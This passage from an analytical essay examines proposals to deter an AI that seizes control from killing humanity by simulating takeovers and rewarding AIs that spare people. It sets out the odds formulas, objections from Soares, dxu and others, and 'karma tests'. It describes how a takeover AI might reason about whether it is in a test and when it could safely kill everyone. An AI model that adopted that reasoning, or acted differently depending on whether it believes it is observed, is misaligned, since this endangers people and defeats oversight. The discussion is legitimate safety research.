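Let $m$ be the number of real takeovers and $n$ the number of simulated ones. Let $x$ be everything an AI can observe about its world. $R(x)$ is the probability that a real takeover happens in a world that looks like $x$, and $S(x)$ is the probability that the simulators choose such a world. On average, $m\,R(x)$ real AIs and $n\,S(x)$ simulated ones observe $x$. If each of them counts equally, the odds of being in a simulation are

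$$\frac{P(\text{simulation}\mid x)}{P(\text{real}\mid x)}=\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{S(x)}{R(x)}$$

Soares's objection includes the factor $2^{-N}$ in $S(x)$ but leaves it out of $R(x)$. If the two distributions are the same, the factor cancels, however large $N$ is.

The amount of entropy therefore doesn't determine the odds. The table compares two groups of simulators, each of which runs two simulations for every real takeover. The careful group simulates the four possible worlds at their real frequencies. The careless group uses the same four frequencies in a different order, so both distributions have 1.75 bits of entropy.

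| World | Real frequency | Careful frequency | Chance of being in a simulation | Careless frequency | Chance of being in a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| D | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 8/9 |

The careless group runs most of its simulations in worlds C and D, where only a quarter of the real takeovers happen. We can measure the mismatch by averaging $\log_2(R(x)/S(x))$ over the real takeovers. This gives 0.875 bits for the careless group and 0 for the careful one. The average is never negative, so no choice of worlds does better by this measure than copying the real frequencies.

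The formula counts every copy of the AI once, however long it runs and whatever it runs on. It also requires a finite number of copies. In an infinite universe, counting may not work, so people talk about the "measure" of each situation instead. Matolcsi's fallback is to let biological life evolve on real planets under an artificial sky, since it is hard to see why those planets should have less measure than the Earth.

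An AI that cares only about its total number of planets can skip the question of which copy it is. Suppose it adopts the rule "spare the people if the world looks like $x$". The rule gains $g$ planets in each simulation of $x$ and loses $c$ in each real case, so it pays off if

$$n\,g\,S(x)>m\,c\,R(x)$$

This is the same condition as before, but now only the total reward $n\,g$ matters. A million simulations offering ten planets each are worth as much as one offering ten million. Soares and Habryka therefore think running huge numbers of simulations is a distraction from the trade itself. Matolcsi largely agrees for an ideally rational AI, but would still run many in case the first AI to take over is a less sophisticated reasoner that simply estimates how likely it is to be in a simulation.

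### What a mismatch costs

Suppose a tenth of civilisations keep control of their AI, and an AI that spares people gives up one part in 100 million of its universe. If the simulators copy the real frequencies perfectly, the civilisations that kept control have to offer about nine parts in 100 million of theirs. Each bit by which $S(x)$ falls short of $R(x)$ doubles this share. At 24 bits, they would have to offer more than their whole universe. Soares thought that even a mature superintelligence could easily be 1,000 bits away from the real distribution.

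But the mismatch matters only if the AI can detect it. Suppose only one in $2^{1000}$ plausible histories could really have developed from the big bang. An AI that could identify those histories would find a ratio $S(x)/R(x)$ of $2^{-1000}$, while one that couldn't would have to treat all the plausible histories alike and would find a ratio of about 1. Matolcsi saw no reason why a newly powerful AI should know the real distribution better than the superintelligences of an old civilisation.

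The argument went on until Matolcsi proposed a bet with outside judges. While they were agreeing on the terms, he convinced Soares that simulators could avoid the calculation. They could hide from the alien civilisations in their region, wait until one was about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that as their sample, so that physical processes would determine the history. Soares conceded that his claim about the simulators' entropy was "straightforwardly incorrect".

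He still thought the hiding was unnecessary, because the older civilisation could openly offer the AI a star in exchange for saved copies of the AI's makers. An AI that expected such offers would have a reason to keep copies, but other aliens might buy them for purposes we wouldn't like. Matolcsi replied that non-evolved simulations would still help if an AI found no friendly aliens within reach.

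If simulators refuse to run a certain kind of world, an AI in such a world can infer that it isn't in one of their simulations. Matolcsi insists that nobody should create an AI that could never be glad to exist. If such an AI appeared in the real world, it could conclude that it wasn't simulated under this rule and kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this risk because he considers the rule more important. This is another drawback of a hard restriction, although here it is the AI rather than the searcher that notices which worlds are missing.

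Matolcsi's suggestion of simulating the Earth inside a much smaller universe has a similar weakness. He hopes it would make an AI suspect that the world outside is far richer than its own. But an AI that sees a universe as large as ours can't be in one of those simulations. The simulations could affect such an AI only indirectly, as a sign that people in still larger universes simulate universes like ours. If there is a largest universe, its inhabitants can't hope that anyone in a larger one is simulating universes like theirs, and Matolcsi admitted that the reasoning then fails once everyone knows how large the universes are.

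### How many civilisations survive

The other factor in the odds is $n/m$, which depends on how many civilisations are left to run simulations. Soares pointed out that a 20 per cent chance of success doesn't mean that a fifth of the quantum branches from here succeed. Our fate may be almost fixed, without our knowing which way. If we are doomed unless 75 fifty-fifty quantum events all go our way, the surviving branches have only $2^{-75}$ of the weight. Hutter's count of stars is also about $2^{75}$, so the survivors could give away their entire universe in exchange for roughly one star for the other branches.

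Branches that split from ours long ago may have survived more often, but they would have many other lost worlds to save and less reason to care about ours in particular.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used Soares's career to argue that the figure of 75 was too pessimistic. Suppose the risk of a takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never been born, and that a single quantum event about 35 years earlier could have determined whether he was. Then one event can change the risk by far more than $2^{-75}$. Soares agreed that 75 events would probably be plenty if they could start 50 years ago, since they would change who was born. His best guess was still that we would need more than 75 if they started today, though he hadn't thought about it in detail.

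Matolcsi includes any civilisation similar enough to ours that its people would think of the same plan before they knew whether they would succeed, so the survivors need not be our close relatives. This raises $n$, but the simulators then have to match the histories of a much wider range of worlds.

### Weighing programs instead of counting copies

An AI that predicts with the universal prior would weigh the programs that match its observations instead of counting copies. The LessWrong user dxu argued that this favours the real world. A program that places the AI in the real world computes the quantum multiverse and picks out a branch. A program that places it in a simulation has to do the same and then find the simulation inside that branch, so it is longer and gets less weight.

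Suppose it takes $\ell$ bits to locate the real AI and $\ell+d$ bits to locate each of $k$ simulated AIs that observe the same world. The odds of being in a simulation are then

$$\frac{k\cdot2^{-(\ell+d)}}{2^{-\ell}}=k\cdot2^{-d}$$

Counting copies gives the right answer only if $d$ is zero. No civilisation could run enough simulations to make up for a thousand extra bits.

Matolcsi thought $d$ would be about zero, because a program has to specify a branch, a planet and a time in either case. This is convincing for his planets with an artificial sky, whose coordinates take about as many bits as the Earth's. It's less clear for a simulation on a server, because nobody has compared the code needed to read the server's memory with the code needed to read a real AI's observations. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that $d$ could be negative if the simulators live in a much simpler universe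 than ours. Those simulators might have no interest in saving people, though.

dxu answered the suggestion that large numbers of simulations would compensate by saying that the simulations happen later than the original events, when the multiverse has split into exponentially more branches. This seems to matter less than it first appears, because although each later branch takes more bits to specify, the weights of all the branches that grow out of one earlier branch still add up to the weight of that branch. The loss comes from the branches where nobody simulates this particular world, and $n\,S(x)$ already accounts for those.

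After Soares's concession, dxu raised a better objection. The simulators can run only a tiny fraction of their distribution. If they choose a trillion worlds from $2^{1000}$, almost all possible worlds are never simulated. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could know that its world was one of these and correctly conclude that it was real. The objection requires the reasoner to distinguish a very good simulation from a perfect one. dxu acknowledged that no limited reasoner can do that, and was unsure how far the argument applies to such reasoners. Soares still expected a superintelligence to be hard to fool, which gives Matolcsi a good reason to demand the commitment early.

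### Would the AI accept?

The AI has to believe that somebody will deliver the promised reward. Wei Dai objected that people today can't bind their descendants, any more than a child can oblige an adult to spend a fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour such a promise if it took only one part in 100 million of the adult's money. Wei Dai doubted that this share would seem small to future people who value every extra planet as much as the last. Another commenter thought that an AI with no idea either way would put the chance of getting the reward at one half, and that this is enough when the reward is large. Matolcsi promised only to argue for the plan, and to spend a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary, unless an unforeseen reason against it turned up.

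Soares also argued that an AI might treat the offer as a threat. If it cares mainly about its own experiences, averaged over all its copies, then creating copies that do badly unless they obey makes it worse off. A sensible agent ignores threats so that nobody gains by making them. Matolcsi answered that his offer isn't a threat, because even an AI that refuses it gets a decent retirement on a server.

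A hostile AI could respond with simulations of its own. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, imagined one that conquers its universe and then simulates many young AIs, so that its younger self would have expected to be in one of those simulations rather than one run by people. According to the inequality above, this shouldn't sway an AI that cares about its total number of planets. It loses no real planets by sparing a simulated Earth, so simulations without rewards don't affect which choice gives it more planets. The hostile AI would have to offer larger rewards for killing people than the friendly simulators offer for sparing them, and Matolcsi thinks this would take more resources than it would be willing to give up.

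Bushnaq expected ordinary bargaining to decide the matter, with a side that has a small chance $p$ of winning getting a share of about $p$. That share might keep humanity alive for a year or for a billion years. Greenblatt thought one part in 100 million of the expected resources would probably be enough to prevent people from being killed.

Greenblatt also doubted that the AI could predict distant civilisations well enough at the time of the takeover, when sparing people would require the AI to give up the most. An AI that is easily swayed by the number of simulations could lose everything it has to the many other civilisations that would make it similar offers.

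Other commenters doubted that an AI would be interested in any of this. One argued that people are confused about how to reason about their own place in the world, and that we have no reason to expect an AI to share our particular confusion. Matolcsi lists this among the ways the plan could fail. He also warns that an AI in a hurry might kill many people during the takeover, even if it intends to spare the rest.

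No experiment has answered this yet, and the answer may depend on what training does to an AI's goals. In February 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered AIs that seek whatever earns the most reward at the end of their current task. A distant party could try to influence such an AI by promising it a reward long after the task ends, but the AI might not know or care about the promise.

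### Karma tests

An AI could also refuse because it has calculated that people never win, which would leave nobody to simulate it. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak*, a post from April 2025, proposes a scenario meant to make that calculation untrustworthy. The simulators would edit what their subjects see and how they reason about logic and mathematics, and would delete any thought that exposed the deception.

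In the post's example, a group of old women rule a fantasy world through magic. Whenever they try to work out from first principles whether magic should exist, the simulators change their reasoning so that its existence seems proven. The simulators also replace torture victims with actors. After a few years, the simulators reveal themselves. If the women have been kind to the weak, they receive great resources in the outside world, and if they have been cruel, they become ordinary citizens.

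An AI that knows of such tests can never be certain that it has really won. The author hopes that even a remote chance of being in a test would persuade it to spend a billionth of its universe on weaker beings. A billionth of the $10^{22}$ stars within reach would be $10^{13}$.

One commenter saw no reason for a civilisation that had never faced a dangerous AI to run these tests, and doubted that we could learn to edit every part of a superintelligence's thinking. The author replied that any group afraid of total defeat would have a reason to run them, and that the subjects could be no smarter than people, as long as they believed they were the most powerful beings in their world.

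Matolcsi's objection, which is harder to answer, is that an AI that doubts logic itself has no way to work out what its simulators want. They might want it to be kind to people, to octopuses, to rocks or to beings that don't exist yet. The author wants it to be kind to all weaker agents, since there is room for everyone. Matolcsi replied that there isn't room for everyone if "agent" and "existing" can mean anything. The AI can't rely on the simplest interpretation either, because in a world with different logic, longer descriptions might deserve more weight than shorter ones.

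The odds formula has the same problem. In Matolcsi's plan, physics determines $R(x)$, and the simulators can approximate it or let real planets generate it. Nobody knows of any distribution over worlds where logic is different, so $S(x)/R(x)$ has no definite value for those worlds. Matolcsi would therefore begin with the branches of history that have split since the release of ChatGPT, and leave worlds with other laws of logic until last. He sees a decent chance that trade with those worlds won't work at all.
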